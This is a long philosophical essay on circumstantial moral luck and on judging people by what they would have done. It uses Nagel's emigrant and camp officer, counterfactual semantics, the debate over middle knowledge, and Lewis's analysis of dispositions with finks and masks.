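# Circumstantial moral luck and judging agents by what they would have done

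## The would-be wrongdoer who never had the chance

Moral luck is luck that affects how much praise or blame a person deserves. Circumstantial moral luck is the kind that arises when two people deserve different praise or blame because they happened to face different choices. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether it exists, and the usual example comes from Thomas Nagel's *Moral Luck* (1979).

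Nagel observed that a concentration camp officer might have lived harmlessly if the Nazis had never come to power, and that a man living harmlessly in Argentina might have become such an officer if he had not left Germany for business in 1930. If the emigrant would freely have served in the camp had he stayed, he is a would-be wrongdoer, meaning someone who never committed a given kind of wrong but would freely have done so in other circumstances.

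Nagel wrote only "might", which is weaker than the problem needs. Carlson, Johansson and Nyman, in *Higher-Order Control*, tighten the case. Their two characters, Collaborator and Expatriate, work for a German firm in the early 1930s. In 1932 the firm moves Expatriate to its Argentinian branch. Collaborator stays, Nazi propaganda gradually wins her over, and she ends up acting very badly. Expatriate does nothing wrong in Argentina, but Carlson and colleagues stipulate that without the transfer he would have given in to the propaganda and acted just as badly. The transfer also ties up a loose end, since Nagel's emigrant may have chosen his own journey. (It is a small loose end. Hardly anyone in 1930 could have moved to Argentina in order to avoid a job in a camp.)

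### Two control principles

The control principle is that people are morally assessable for an act, outcome or trait only to the extent that it depends on factors under their control. The comparative control principle is that two people do not merit different moral assessments if they differ only because of factors beyond their control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004, revised 2025) treats the comparative principle as a corollary of the control principle and supports both with everyday cases. If a woman steps on your toes, you stop wanting to blame her once you learn that someone pushed her. If two drivers take every precaution, but a dog runs in front of one car and dies, few people would blame that driver more than the other.

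Applied to the officer and the emigrant, the reasoning goes like this:

1. The officer freely did terrible things in the camp, and the emigrant did nothing of the kind.
2. Had the emigrant stayed in Germany, he would freely have done the same things.
3. So the two men differ only because one of them was in Germany when the Nazis ruled it and the other was not, and neither man controlled the events that made this matter.
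4. By the comparative control principle, the two men merit the same moral assessment.
5. In ordinary judgment, the officer deserves severe blame and the emigrant deserves none, or far less.

The last two lines conflict, so we must reject the principle, the ordinary judgment, or one of the earlier claims about the two men. The comparative principle alone requires only that we assess the men equally, which could mean blaming the emigrant as much as the officer or blaming the officer as little as the emigrant.

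The claim that the men differ "only" through factors beyond their control is probably the step most open to challenge, because the officer made choices that he controlled in the ordinary sense. *What Makes Circumstantial Luck Different and Why it Matters* (Kahn, 2024) builds on this point. When a reckless driver kills a pedestrian, the death is both a matter of luck and the thing we judge the driver for. In circumstantial luck, the situation is a matter of luck, but we judge what the person does in it. On Kahn's account, someone can be lucky or unlucky to get the opportunity to act as a hero or a scoundrel without being lucky to act as she does. That helps explain why the officer has no excuse, but it is less clear that it justifies judging him more harshly than the emigrant, whose record is clean only because he never faced the same choice.

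### Nagel's verdict

Nagel uneasily sided with the ordinary judgment. He wrote that the citizens of Nazi Germany had an opportunity to behave heroically by opposing the regime, or to behave badly, and that most of them are culpable for failing that test. Citizens of other countries never faced it. Some of them might have behaved just as badly in similar circumstances, but they did not, and so they "are not similarly culpable". More generally, he wrote that people judge one another for what they actually do, "not just for what they would have done". The word "just" leaves room for some judgment of the emigrant, though Nagel did not develop this idea.

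Nagel thought this verdict described moral practice correctly but was also paradoxical. A man is responsible only for his own conduct, yet that conduct depends on many things he didn't control, such as where he was born, who governs the country and where his employer sends him. So he is not responsible for the facts that determine what he is responsible for. Nagel denied that this is a contradiction, and he seems right, since one can consistently hold a man responsible for a murder and not for the political conditions in which he committed it. It is still odd that a man's guilt can depend on whether he was sent abroad on business.

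Nagel denied that the control principle is just an overgeneralization from familiar excuses such as force and ignorance, with the emigrant as a counterexample. He argued that when people notice a new way in which someone lacked control, the lack seems relevant to them in that case too, so they are not merely applying a general rule. He compared the problem to skepticism about knowledge, where ordinary standards, consistently applied, seem to undermine almost every claim to knowledge. He offered no solution and believed that in a sense there is none. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other philosophers instead treat ordinary blame as evidence against the principle, including Robert Adams, who considers blame for racist attitudes, and Michael Moore, who considers blame for harmful results.

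How far ordinary judgment supports moral luck is partly an empirical question, and the experiments don't yet cover cases like the emigrant's. Nautilus' *How Considering False Histories Changes Our Moral Judgments* reports that 90 percent of people polled reject moral luck as an abstract principle, but cites a 2014 study by the psychologist Heather Lench and colleagues in which luck affected people's verdicts on hypothetical cases. Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery, whose experiments the Stanford Encyclopedia describes, found that the effect depends on how the cases are presented. Participants who compared two agents side by side tended to judge them equally blameworthy despite different outcomes. Participants who saw only one story blamed the agent more when the outcome was worse, largely because they thought that agent had been more negligent. These findings all concern luck in outcomes,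 which Martin and Cushman (2016) identify as the type psychologists have studied most. They may not carry over to the emigrant, because an outcome can mislead people about what an agent was thinking, whereas the emigrant's story states what he would have done.

### Luck in the situations a person faces

Nagel distinguished four kinds of luck:

- Resultant luck is luck in how a person's actions turn out, as when two drivers neglect their brakes and only one of them meets a child in the road.
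- Constitutive luck is luck in a person's inclinations, capacities and temperament.
- Causal luck is luck in how earlier events determine what a person does, which for Nagel is the problem of free will.
- Circumstantial luck is luck in the problems and situations that a person faces.

Circumstantial luck can hide virtue as well as vice. If a person never faces danger, her moral record will not show whether she would have acted bravely or run. Nagel's footnote to this point quotes Thomas Gray's elegy for the villagers in a country churchyard, where there may lie "Some Cromwell, guiltless of his country's blood". Gray's villager has the character of a Cromwell but never had a civil war to fight, and Gray, like Nagel, does not blame him for what he would have done.

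Circumstantial moral luck covers two different kinds of case. In one, a person never gets the opportunity to do wrong. Kahn takes an example from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, in which one judge takes a bribe, while a second judge, who would also have taken it, never gets an offer. The judges may be exactly alike until the first is offered the bribe. In the other kind, a different upbringing or environment makes a different person. Kahn uses the real case of Oskar Stöhr and Jack Yufe, identical twins born in Trinidad in 1933 whose parents soon separated. Stöhr's mother took him to Germany, where he grew up Catholic and joined the Hitler Youth. Yufe stayed with his father, grew up Jewish and later served in the Israeli Navy. Kahn asks readers to suppose that each would have turned out much like the other if they had changed places. Their being twins gives this supposition some support.

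The emigrant's story fits either pattern. He may have boarded the ship already willing to do what the officer did, and lacked only the opportunity. Or he may have been an unremarkable businessman whom years of propaganda and promotion would have turned into an officer; Collaborator's gradual corruption is of this second kind. "He would have done it" is true of him either way, but in the first version it describes the man who landed in Argentina, while in the second it describes, at least in large part, a man he never became. I think failing to separate the two versions obscures much of the disagreement about the emigrant.

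### The ring of Gyges

Plato raised an older form of the question by asking what someone would do if they could not be caught. In Book II of *The Republic*, Glaucon tells the story of Gyges, a shepherd in the service of the king of Lydia. After an earthquake opens the ground, Gyges climbs down and takes a gold ring from a corpse inside a hollow bronze horse. He later discovers that he becomes invisible when he turns the ring's setting inward and reappears when he turns it outward. He then gets himself sent to court as a messenger, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the kingdom.

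Glaucon next imagines two such rings, one for a just man and one for an unjust man, and claims that both men would end up stealing and killing as they pleased. He infers that people act justly only because they cannot safely do otherwise. His brother Adeimantus adds that most people who condemn injustice do so because cowardice, old age or some other weakness keeps them from practicing it. The only exceptions he allows are the few who have divine inspiration or real knowledge. Glaucon says outright that he does not hold this view, and both brothers want Socrates to refute it.

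The ring removes a restraint, the fear of detection, and leaves the wearer's desires as they were, whereas staying in Germany would have exposed the emigrant to orders, rewards, and colleagues who thought the work normal. Bad conduct with the ring is therefore better evidence of what a person wanted all along. Glaucon draws a conclusion about what people are like, but not about how much blame an honest shepherd without a ring deserves.

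### What is true of him, what he deserves, how others may treat him

Glaucon's claim about the just man is a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. A disposition is a property that tends to show itself in a certain response under certain conditions. A glass is fragile while it sits on the shelf, and a judge can be corruptible before anyone offers her money. Counterfactuals and dispositions are closely related but not always interchangeable. In the case of the businessman whom Germany would have corrupted, it may be true that he would have served in the camp even though he is not yet disposed to do so.

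A person is blameworthy if they deserve blame. Character evaluation is judging what a person is like, for instance cruel or honest, rather than what they are to blame for. Nagel describes an envious man who congratulates his rivals cordially and does nothing to spoil their success. He is still envious, and people think worse of him for it. Whether he deserves blame for a feeling he cannot help is a separate question, and Kant, on Nagel's reading, thought it made no sense to condemn someone for such a feeling.

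Lillehammer, in *Moral luck and moral performance*, shows how the two kinds of judgment can combine. Citizen A would help a person in danger, meets one, and helps. Citizen B would help too but never meets anyone in danger. Citizen C is cold-hearted, meets someone in danger and does nothing. Citizen D is just as cold-hearted but never meets anyone in danger. A and B have the same disposition, as do C and D, but only A helps anyone. Lillehammer thinks people would sensibly rank A above B, B above D, and D above C, which requires attention to both disposition and conduct. He accepts such rankings as a working assumption, so the example illustrates circumstantial moral luck more than it proves it. The emigrant is in D's position, though his disposition is far worse if he was already willing to do wrong when he left Germany.

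There are three questions about the emigrant. The first is whether there is a fact about what he would have done, and whether anything in his present character makes it true. The second is what he deserves, given those facts. The third is how others may treat him, and the answer does not follow automatically from what he deserves. His neighbors in Argentina might reasonably refuse to put him in charge of a prison even if they don't think him guilty of anything. Or they might suspect that he deserves blame but lack the evidence that would entitle them to act on it.

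The main answers differ in which of these questions they address and which of the conflicting claims they reject. Some philosophers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, deny that large classes of such counterfactuals are true or false. Michael Zimmerman holds that the emigrant is as blameworthy as the officer, though there is nothing he is to blame *for*. Norvin Richards agrees that the two deserve the same judgment but thinks other people may know too little to treat them alike. Another group separates character from blame, so that the emigrant can be a bad man without being culpable. Defenders of moral luck such as Robert Hartman reject the control principle and accept that circumstances can make the officer more blameworthy. Roger Crisp and Philip Swenson argue that the opportunities even out, because a harder test brings more credit for passing and less blame for failing.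 Thoroughgoing skeptics apply the control principle to character and causes as well as circumstances, and conclude that nobody, including the officer, deserves blame.

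## Whether there is a fact about what someone would have done

The argument for judging the emigrant and the officer alike works only if the emigrant would freely have served in the camp had he stayed. Carlson and colleagues could stipulate this about Expatriate because they invented her. For a real businessman in Buenos Aires, someone has to explain what makes the claim true, because he never faced the choice and so there is no record of what he chose.

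### The most similar worlds

Most philosophers explain counterfactuals by an approach that Robert Stalnaker introduced in 1968 and David Lewis revised in 1973. Both rely on possible worlds, meaning complete ways that things could have gone, and both rank these worlds by how much they resemble the actual one. The philosopher Alan Hájek, in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* (2025), sets out the two definitions, with A for the "if" part and C for what follows:

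- On Stalnaker's account, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true when C happens in the one world most similar to ours in which A happens.
- On Lewis's account, it is true when some world with both A and C is more similar to ours than any world with A but without C.

Suppose nobody ever struck a certain dry match. To check whether it would have lit, we consider possible worlds that are the same as ours until just before the moment in question, then differ only as much as it takes for someone to strike the match, and follow the laws of nature from there. If the match lights in those worlds, the counterfactual "if someone had struck the match, it would have lit" is true.

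Not every resemblance between worlds can count. If the emigrant had stayed and behaved decently, his record would be clean, as it is in our world, but that resemblance is no reason to think he would have behaved decently. Kit Fine raised this problem for Lewis with an example about President Nixon and the nuclear button. If Nixon had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear war, even though a world in which the button fails and life goes on looks much more like ours. Lewis replied that avoiding large violations of the laws of nature matters most, and that approximate similarity in particular facts matters little or not at all. So the relevant worlds for the emigrant are those that share our history up to about 1930 and in which he starts out with his actual character.

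Stalnaker and Lewis disagree about what happens when several worlds tie for closest. Lewis's example was a pair of composers, Bizet, who was French, and Verdi, who was Italian. If they had been compatriots, would both have been French or both Italian? Neither world seems closer to ours. The emigrant may be in the same position, joining the camp staff in some of the closest worlds where he gets the offer and refusing in others. The verdicts then differ:

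| Account | "He would have served" | "He would have refused" | "One of these two is true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalnaker, 1968 | true or false | the opposite | true |
| Stalnaker, 1981 | indeterminate | indeterminate | true |
| Lewis, 1973 | false | false | false |

Stalnaker's first account assumes a single closest world, so one of the two statements has to be true, a principle called conditional excluded middle. In 1981 he made the choice among tied worlds arbitrary and counted a counterfactual as true only if it is true on every choice. Each statement about the emigrant is then indeterminate, but "one or the other" is still true because it holds on every choice.

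Conditional excluded middle probably appeals partly because it resembles a trivial truth, that the emigrant would have either served or refused if he had faced the offer. This is true because he does one or the other in every world where he faces it. It doesn't follow that either "he would have served" or "he would have refused" is true. "He might have served and he might not have" sounds like a complete answer, and Lewis's account allows it. The moral argument requires "he would have served" to be true, so it hardly matters whether that claim is false or merely indeterminate.

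### What "if he had stayed" leaves open

The closest worlds in which the emigrant stayed depend on what exactly is being supposed. One supposition is that the man of 1930, with the opinions and scruples he had when he boarded the ship, receives a camp commandant's offer in 1938. Another is that he lives through those eight years in Germany before receiving it. He might refuse in the first case and accept in the second. A third is that he spends the eight years in Argentina and receives the offer on a business trip home.

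Lewis's ordering favors the version in which he lives through the eight years, because those worlds need only one small departure from our history, in 1930, whereas putting the man of 1930 straight into 1938 would take a miracle. But someone who wants to know what the emigrant was like when he sailed will care about the version with the man of 1930. Lewis's semantics doesn't settle which of the two questions is worth asking.

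Robert Hartman faces this problem in *Against Luck-Free Moral Responsibility* with his example of Ben, an ordinary, reasonably decent man. In a nearby world, Ben's parents die in a plane crash after maintenance errors, and Ben comes to want revenge and kills several airline employees. A referee objected that by the time of the killings the two Bens are so different that the murderer's world is no longer near. Hartman replied that the two histories match exactly until the parents either board the plane or don't, which could easily have gone either way. His reply seems right about how near the worlds are, but it doesn't show how much the murderer's acts reveal about the Ben whose parents stayed home.

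Fixing the date still leaves a lot open. The firm might have canceled the transfer, or the emigrant might have fallen ill, or quarreled with his manager and lost his job. He would have had different colleagues and faced different pressures in each case, and in many such cases nobody would have offered him a post in a camp.

Determinism would not settle whether there is a fact about what someone would have done, even though in a deterministic world the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. Dorothy Edgington, whom Hájek quotes, explained why. Deterministic laws yield an outcome only from an exact starting state, and "if you had tossed the coin" covers a huge number of exact tosses, some of which end in heads and some in tails. "If he had stayed in Germany" likewise covers a huge number of exact histories.

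Hájek makes the same point in *Most Counterfactuals are False*, a book-length draft, using a thin glass that has one tough spot on its base. He argues that "If someone struck this glass, it would break" is false because the blow might land on the tough spot. He thinks an unspecific "if" works like a long list of alternatives, and that one bad alternative is enough to make the counterfactual false. For example, he rejects "If we were in Rome or Baghdad, we would be in Italy" because we might be in Baghdad. Similarity theorists can answer that unlikely alternatives belong to more distant worlds and don't count, but this commits them to accepting the sentence about Italy if the Rome worlds happen to be closer. The emigrant may be like the glass, since he may have had, say, a brother-in-law who would have talked him out of the job if the two had happened to meet in 1936.

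One remedy is to specify every detail in the "if" clause. Hartman defines the relevant counterfactuals as claims about what a person would freely do in some maximally specified circumstance. Under determinism, each such claim is definitely true or false. But there are countless such claims about the emigrant, covering different possible histories, and he serves in some of these histories and not in others. Nothing obvious makes one of them *the* history he would have had. We could ask in what share of them he serves, but that is a question about probability.

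### David at Keilah

A different difficulty arises if free choices are not determined. It goes back to a dispute in the 1580s between Jesuits and Dominicans over how God could control human history if people have free will. The Dominicans seemed to hold that God causally determines what people do. The Jesuit Luis de Molina answered that God arranges circumstances in which he knows people will freely act as he plans. This requires God to know what every possible person would freely do in every possible situation. The Jesuits called this middle knowledge, because it falls between God's knowledge of what is merely possible and of what is actual.

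The Jesuits' favorite proof text was a story in the first book of Samuel. David has rescued the city of Keilah from the Philistines and settled his men there when he hears that King Saul plans to besiege it. Through an ephod, apparently an instrument of divination that gave yes-or-no answers, he asks God whether Saul will come and whether the men of Keilah will hand him over. The answer to both is yes, so David leaves for the hills, and neither the siege nor the betrayal takes place. The Jesuits concluded that God knew two counterfactuals about free choices: that Saul would besiege the city if David stayed, and that its men would surrender David if Saul did.

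Robert Adams (1977), in *Middle Knowledge and the Problem of Evil*, doubted that either counterfactual was ever true. By "free" he meant what the Jesuits meant, that nothing logically or causally determines the act, which philosophers now call libertarian freedom. He then went through what might make the claim about Saul true:

- The siege itself could make a prediction of it true, but there was no siege.
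- Logical necessity is implausible, since there is no contradiction in Saul's staying home.
- Causal necessity would do the job, but then Saul would not have acted freely.
- Saul's intentions and character do not necessitate anything. A free agent can change his plans, fail to carry them out or act out of character.

The grounding objection is that if a choice is free and undetermined, nothing seems to make it true that someone would have chosen one way rather than another. Adams thought Saul's character and intentions could support only the claim that he would *probably* have besieged the city. Likewise, the emigrant's ambition and respect for authority may have made it likely that he would serve, but if he would have been free in this sense, he could still have refused.

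Molina explained that God's intellect is so perfect that he knows with certainty what is in itself uncertain. Another Jesuit, Francisco Suárez, rejected this, arguing that comprehending a thing means understanding everything about it. He proposed instead that every possible person has either the property of being someone who would freely do a certain act in a certain situation or the property of being someone who would freely refrain, and that nothing further explains which of the two a person has. Adams replied that he had no idea what such a property would be, though he admitted that it is hard to refute people who claim to understand something you don't.

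H. Orri Stefánsson (2017) defends a similar idea in *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics*. He argues that we can save ordinary counterfactuals by accepting primitive modal facts, which are facts about what would happen that need no deeper explanation. If he and Suárez are right, two emigrants could have exactly the same beliefs, desires and intentions and still differ in what they would have done in the same camp. That would give the moral argument its premise, but such a difference seems an awkward thing to blame a man for. It is hard to see what control someone in Argentina has over which of these facts is true of him, and the purpose of the argument was to remove that kind of luck.

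### Plantinga's reply

Alvin Plantinga arrived at something like middle knowledge independently of the Jesuits and defended it in the 1970s with the similarity account. On his view, "Saul would have besieged the city" is true if a world where David stays and Saul besieges the city is more similar to ours than any world where David stays and Saul does not.

Adams thought this only restated the problem. Similarity in Saul's character may well favor the worlds with a siege. But if that settled the matter, people would always have acted in character under other circumstances, and we firmly believe that they might not have. Lewis's version has the same problem. Hartman considers Alice, who has a free and undetermined choice in some circumstance. Worlds that match ours in laws and history up to the moment of choice include some in which she does the act and some in which she doesn't. These worlds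 are equally close to ours, so on Lewis's account it is false that she would do it. Plantinga responded by revising Lewis's semantics so that such counterfactuals can be true.

He also offered an example in which the answer looks obvious. Curley Smith, a fictional mayor of Boston, takes a bribe of $35,000 to drop his opposition to a freeway. Would he still have taken a bribe if it had been $36,000? Adams agreed that he would, explaining that Smith really did take a bribe and that the extra thousand dollars would not have made this any less likely. This explanation also applies to the camp officer, who would presumably have served for slightly higher pay, but not to the emigrant, who never served at all.

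Adams found another case more troubling. If he had asked his butcher for a pound of ground beef, the butcher would certainly have sold it to him, and we don't think this makes the butcher unfree. Adams saw three possibilities: the butcher's character would have determined the sale, there was a minute chance of refusal that everyone ignores, or his character made the sale certain without determining it. He rejected the third because he could not make sense of non-causal certainty, but admitted he was not entirely satisfied with the other two. This case is probably the best evidence for Plantinga's side. Still, we are confident about the butcher largely because he had no motive to refuse, whereas the emigrant, unless he was already a monster, would have had strong reasons to refuse a job in a camp.

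According to Hartman, Plantinga later answered more directly that he found it clearer that some counterfactuals about free choices are true than that every such truth needs something concrete to make it true. Others have gone further and denied that any truth needs this. The dispute has not moved much further. People who think free will is compatible with determinism can avoid this dispute if human choices are in fact determined, because the full circumstances would then settle what the emigrant does. They still face the problem that the "if" does not fully specify those circumstances.

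### Why a high chance is not enough

Hájek thinks the problem extends far beyond free choices, and that most of the counterfactuals people utter are false. He borrows two stories from Stalnaker. In the first, Tweedledee and Tweedledum toss a coin, and a thief runs off with it before they can look. One says it landed heads and the other says tails, and one of them must be right. In the second, the thief takes the coin before the toss, and they argue about how it *would* have landed. Here there seems to be no fact that would make either of them right. Hájek concludes that both are wrong, because a chancy process that never takes place has no particular outcome it would have had.

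It is natural to reply that this applies to fair coins and not to lopsided chances. Hájek's answer is an argument by contradiction:

1. Suppose that whatever would have a very high chance of happening would happen.
2. Imagine a coin with a 0.999999 chance of heads and a series of 100 million tosses. By the supposition, the first toss would land heads, and so would the second, and so on for each toss.
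3. If each toss would land heads, then they would all land heads.
4. But the chance of getting heads every time is about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴, and we should expect about 100 tails. By the same supposition, the tosses would *not* all land heads.

Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other. The move from each toss to all of them is valid on both Stalnaker's and Lewis's accounts, so Hájek blames the supposition, and raising the threshold for a "very high" chance doesn't help because one can always imagine a longer series. A career in a camp is also a series. Suppose it takes a hundred separate decisions to go along, each with a 99 percent chance. If the decisions were independent, the chance of going along every time would be only about 37 percent. (They would not be independent, since going along once tends to make it easier to go along again, but the figure shows how little "he would very likely have complied"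 at each step settles about the whole career.)

Hájek applies this even to "if I were to jump, I would come down", because quantum mechanics leaves a tiny chance that he would not. He grants that such statements are fine to assert but maintains that they are false. Many philosophers reply that we rightly ignore such possibilities in ordinary conversation, so the statement is true when we make it and becomes false only when someone brings up quantum mechanics. Hájek objects that the chance exists whether or not anyone has it in mind.

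One can side with his critics about jumping and still doubt the claim about the emigrant. Unlike a remote physical possibility, the chance that a particular man would have refused to work in a concentration camp is something anyone judging him ought to consider, and for most men it was surely far greater than one in a million.

### A 99 percent chance that Georg would have killed

Michael Zimmerman, who defends equal blame, anticipated this problem. In his example, an assassin named George shoots his target, while another, Georg, would have done the same if an accident had not kept him from firing. Suppose there is no fact about what Georg would have done, only a probability of 0.99 that he would freely have killed. Zimmerman wrote in 2002 that, in that case, either Georg is 99 percent as responsible as George, or there is a 99 percent chance that he is exactly as responsible. He leaned toward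 the second option.

Nathan Hanna (2012), in *Moral Luck Defended*, points out that "probably" can go in two places:

- Probably, Georg would have killed his target if he had had a clear shot.
- If Georg had had a clear shot, he would have had a high chance of killing his target.

Zimmerman's preferred answer depends on the first statement, that an ordinary counterfactual is probably true. Someone who thinks such counterfactuals cannot be true cannot use that answer, because if "he would have killed" is bound to be false, the probability that it is true is zero, not 0.99. Suárez had conflated the two statements in the same way, arguing that "Saul would probably besiege the city" can only mean that "Saul would besiege the city" is probably true. Adams answered that the sentence with "probably" describes tendencies toward a siege that would definitely have existed if David had stayed.

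The second statement avoids the grounding objection, since Georg's mood, plans and reasons can make it true that his chance of killing would have been high. To blame Georg on that basis, Zimmerman would have to say that he is 99 percent as responsible as George. In Hanna's counterexample, the accident doesn't happen, and Georg gets his clear shot but decides not to take it. It is still true that he had a 99 percent chance of killing, just as a coin can have a 99 percent chance of heads and land tails. But he is plainly not 99 percent as responsible as a man who committed murder.

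Zimmerman could add that the rule applies only until the person makes his choice. Georg would then be 99 percent as culpable as a murderer until he lowered the rifle, which would absolve him. Hanna finds this absurd, especially when the probabilities are low. A cashier with a 5 percent chance of stealing from an open till would be 5 percent as culpable as a thief while the till was locked, and could clear herself only by being left alone with the money without stealing any. Georg is guilty of something before he decides, but this doesn't help Zimmerman, because Georg's guilt comes from planning a murder and going out with a rifle, and the emigrant did nothing comparable.

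The 99 percent rule would not remove luck from blame anyway. As Hartman notes, George is fully blameworthy because he actually fired, so a 1 percent difference in blame would still depend on the accident.

### What is left if there are only probabilities

If we can say only that the emigrant would have had a high chance of serving, the comparative control principle no longer implies that he is as much to blame as the officer. The officer chose to serve, and the emigrant might have refused if given the same choice, so luck may not be the only difference between them. Hanna draws the weaker conclusion that Georg would *probably* have been as responsible as George, which is compatible with Georg having been lucky and now being less to blame.

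Hanna adds in a note that a person can be morally lucky even when there is no fact about what he would have done. For example, someone may never come across a drowning child. If he had, he would have either saved the child and earned praise or let it die and earned blame, so his moral standing would have changed either way. The emigrant missed a test of this kind. So anyone who hopes to eliminate circumstantial luck by appealing to counterfactuals needs all of them to have definite answers.

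The probability that someone would have acted a certain way also depends on the circumstances we assume. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a man like the emigrant had a 90 percent chance of accepting a post in a camp if offered one, but that only one in fifty such men who stayed in Germany got the offer. Given only that he stayed, his chance of serving was under 2 percent. Both figures could be correct, yet they would leave very different impressions of him. The 90 percent figure is more informative about the man, though it still matters whether it describes him as he was in 1930 or as he would have been after eight years under the Nazis.

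A probability is often enough for deciding how to treat someone. Adams remarks that a prudent man could act on the claim that the men of Keilah would *probably* betray David. David could take his men into the hills for that reason without supposing that anyone in the city had yet wronged him.

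## Dispositions that circumstances hide, remove or imitate

Even if nothing makes it true that the emigrant would have served in the camp, he may still have been the sort of man who serves. This depends on what a disposition is. If "he was disposed to serve" just means "he would have served if someone had asked him", then any doubt about the counterfactual is also a doubt about his character. Many philosophers once took this definition for granted, but most now reject it.

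### The simple analysis and its counterexamples

On the simple conditional analysis, a thing is disposed to give response R to stimulus S if and only if it would give R if S occurred. On this view, a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if someone struck it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) lists Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine among the analysis's supporters. The analysis seems to fit people too. An irascible man, to use an example from Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), would become angry if someone provoked him. Lewis nevertheless argues that the analysis is false.

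His main counterexample comes from C. B. Martin and circulated for years before Martin published it in 1994. Suppose a wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Martin imagined connecting a dead wire to a machine, the electro-fink, that makes the wire live whenever a conductor touches it. The wire would conduct on contact, so by the simple analysis it is live even before contact, when in fact it is dead. The machine can also run in reverse and make a live wire dead on contact, so that the wire is live before contact but would not conduct if touched.

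A fink is something that removes or creates a disposition just when the disposition would be tested. One objection to Martin is about timing. If the live wire stays live for even an instant after contact, it conducts for that instant, and if it goes dead at the very moment of contact, the example requires a kind of instantaneous causation that we don't find in nature. Lewis answered that many responses take time. If the response is a current strong and long enough to electrocute someone, the reversed electro-fink can be an ordinary fast circuit breaker, which lets some current through but cuts it off before anyone dies. Panic and rage also take time to build, so something could remove a person's disposition to either while the response is still building.

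A mask leaves the disposition in place and blocks its effects. In an example that goes back to Mark Johnston (1992), a fragile glass would not break if someone struck it, because packing material protects it without changing the glass itself. Alexander Bird (1998) called such things antidotes, as when someone swallows arsenic, which is still poisonous, along with a remedy. *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism* (Schrenk 2010) discusses another of Bird's examples, a uranium pile that would undergo a runaway reaction if boron rods did not absorb the radiation.

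A mimic produces the typical response in something that lacks the disposition. Lewis describes a styrofoam dish that makes a distinctive sound when someone strikes it, and a Hater of Styrofoam who tears the dish apart whenever he hears that sound. While the Hater is within earshot, the dish would end up broken if someone struck it, yet it hardly seems fragile. (Lewis was not sure whether calling it fragile would be false or merely misleading.)

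Some philosophers still defend the simple analysis. Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen claim that a glass in packing is not disposed to break when struck. They say it is only disposed to break when struck *without* the packing, and it is true that it would break if struck that way. Hájek, in *Minkish dispositions*, partly agrees. He thinks finks refute the analysis of everyday words such as "fragile" but not of the explicit phrase "disposed to break when struck", though he has his own counterexamples to the analysis of that phrase.

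### Lewis's repair

Lewis kept the idea that dispositions have something to do with counterfactuals, but added the cause of the response. When a fragile glass breaks, some property of the glass, such as its molecular structure, joins with the blow to cause the breaking. He called this property the causal basis of the disposition. His analysis, slightly rearranged, is that a thing is disposed at time *t* to respond in way R to stimulus S if and only if:

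1. at *t*, the thing has some intrinsic property B;
2. there is a later time *t′* such that, if S occurred at *t* and the thing kept B until *t′*,
3. S and the thing's having B would together cause it to do R, and
4. they would be the complete cause of R, as far as the thing's own intrinsic properties are concerned.

An intrinsic property is one that a thing has regardless of its surroundings, so perfect duplicates share all their intrinsic properties. Lewis defends the requirement that dispositions have an intrinsic basis with the story of a sorcerer who is fond of a certain glass and would make it unbreakable the moment anyone struck it. Until then he does nothing, and the glass is exactly like the others from its production line. Those glasses are fragile, so this one must be fragile too. The inclination to protect it belongs to the sorcerer. Similarly, Lewis's Willie is a weakling and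 a pacifist, and anyone who bothers him gets hurt, but only because he has a very big brother, so the disposition to hurt people who bother Willie belongs to his brother.

The clause about keeping B handles finks that remove a disposition. A live wire on a reversed electro-fink would lose the property that makes it conduct, but it would conduct if it kept that property for long enough. Lewis points out that holding *all* of a thing's intrinsic properties fixed would go too far, because a glass that stayed exactly as it was under a blow could not bend or vibrate, so it could not break. Similarly, a man whose mind stayed exactly as it was could not consider an offer.

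The causal clause rules out irrelevant properties. The dead wire on the electro-fink would keep its color while it conducted, but the color would not cause it to conduct, so the wire doesn't count as live.

Suppose that in 1930 the emigrant already had the ambition of a camp officer but not the contempt for the victims, which only years of propaganda would have given him. If he had stayed and served, his ambition would have been one of the causes. If Lewis's analysis didn't require a complete cause, it could therefore count him as disposed to serve before he left Germany. Under that requirement, he isn't disposed to serve yet, because he still lacks the contempt, which is an essential part of the cause.

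Masks are harder for Lewis's analysis to handle. If someone strikes the packed glass, it keeps its molecular structure the whole time and still doesn't break, so his analysis implies that it is not disposed to break when struck. Lewis replied that we can choose how to describe the disposition. We could define a poison as something disposed to kill when swallowed and add that antidotes mask this, or as something disposed to kill when swallowed *without its antidote*. He preferred the second definition and thought the two might differ only in wording.

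The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out a tension here. An unpacked duplicate of the glass is surely disposed to break when struck, so if duplicates always have the same dispositions, as Lewis insisted in the case of the sorcerer, the packed glass has this disposition too. Choi's *Improving Bird's antidotes* (2003) argues that Bird's cases refute conditional analyses only if dispositions are intrinsic. Lewis assumed that they are, so he can't easily avoid the problem. Schlosser's *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* agrees that Lewis solves the problem of finks but not that of masks, and proposes a further revision.

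Adding exceptions to the stimulus creates another problem, because the list of things that could save a glass has no obvious end. Saying instead that the glass would break under normal conditions is trivial if "normal" just means that nothing prevents the breaking.

### Four people

A prison guard enjoys hurting people, but a supervisor is watching him and would pull him away at once if he attacked anyone. If a prisoner defied him now, he would not beat the prisoner. He is still cruel, and it would be strange to say that his character improves when the supervisor arrives and gets worse again when she leaves. She masks his cruelty, meaning that she keeps him from acting on it without removing it.

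Most supervisors rely on deterrence, though. If the guard holds back because he is afraid of losing his job, his own fear is part of what stops him, so this mask is partly internal to him. Glaucon's ring would remove this kind of restraint.

A man has run away from every threat he has faced, all of them minor. In a serious fire he would start to panic, but then the danger would steady him and he would help others out. So he would not run from a serious fire. By Lewis's analysis he may still be a coward today, because he would run if his present timidity lasted through the emergency. The danger counts as a fink only if it would change something in him. If it wouldn't, he was already disposed to be brave in serious danger but had never found out.

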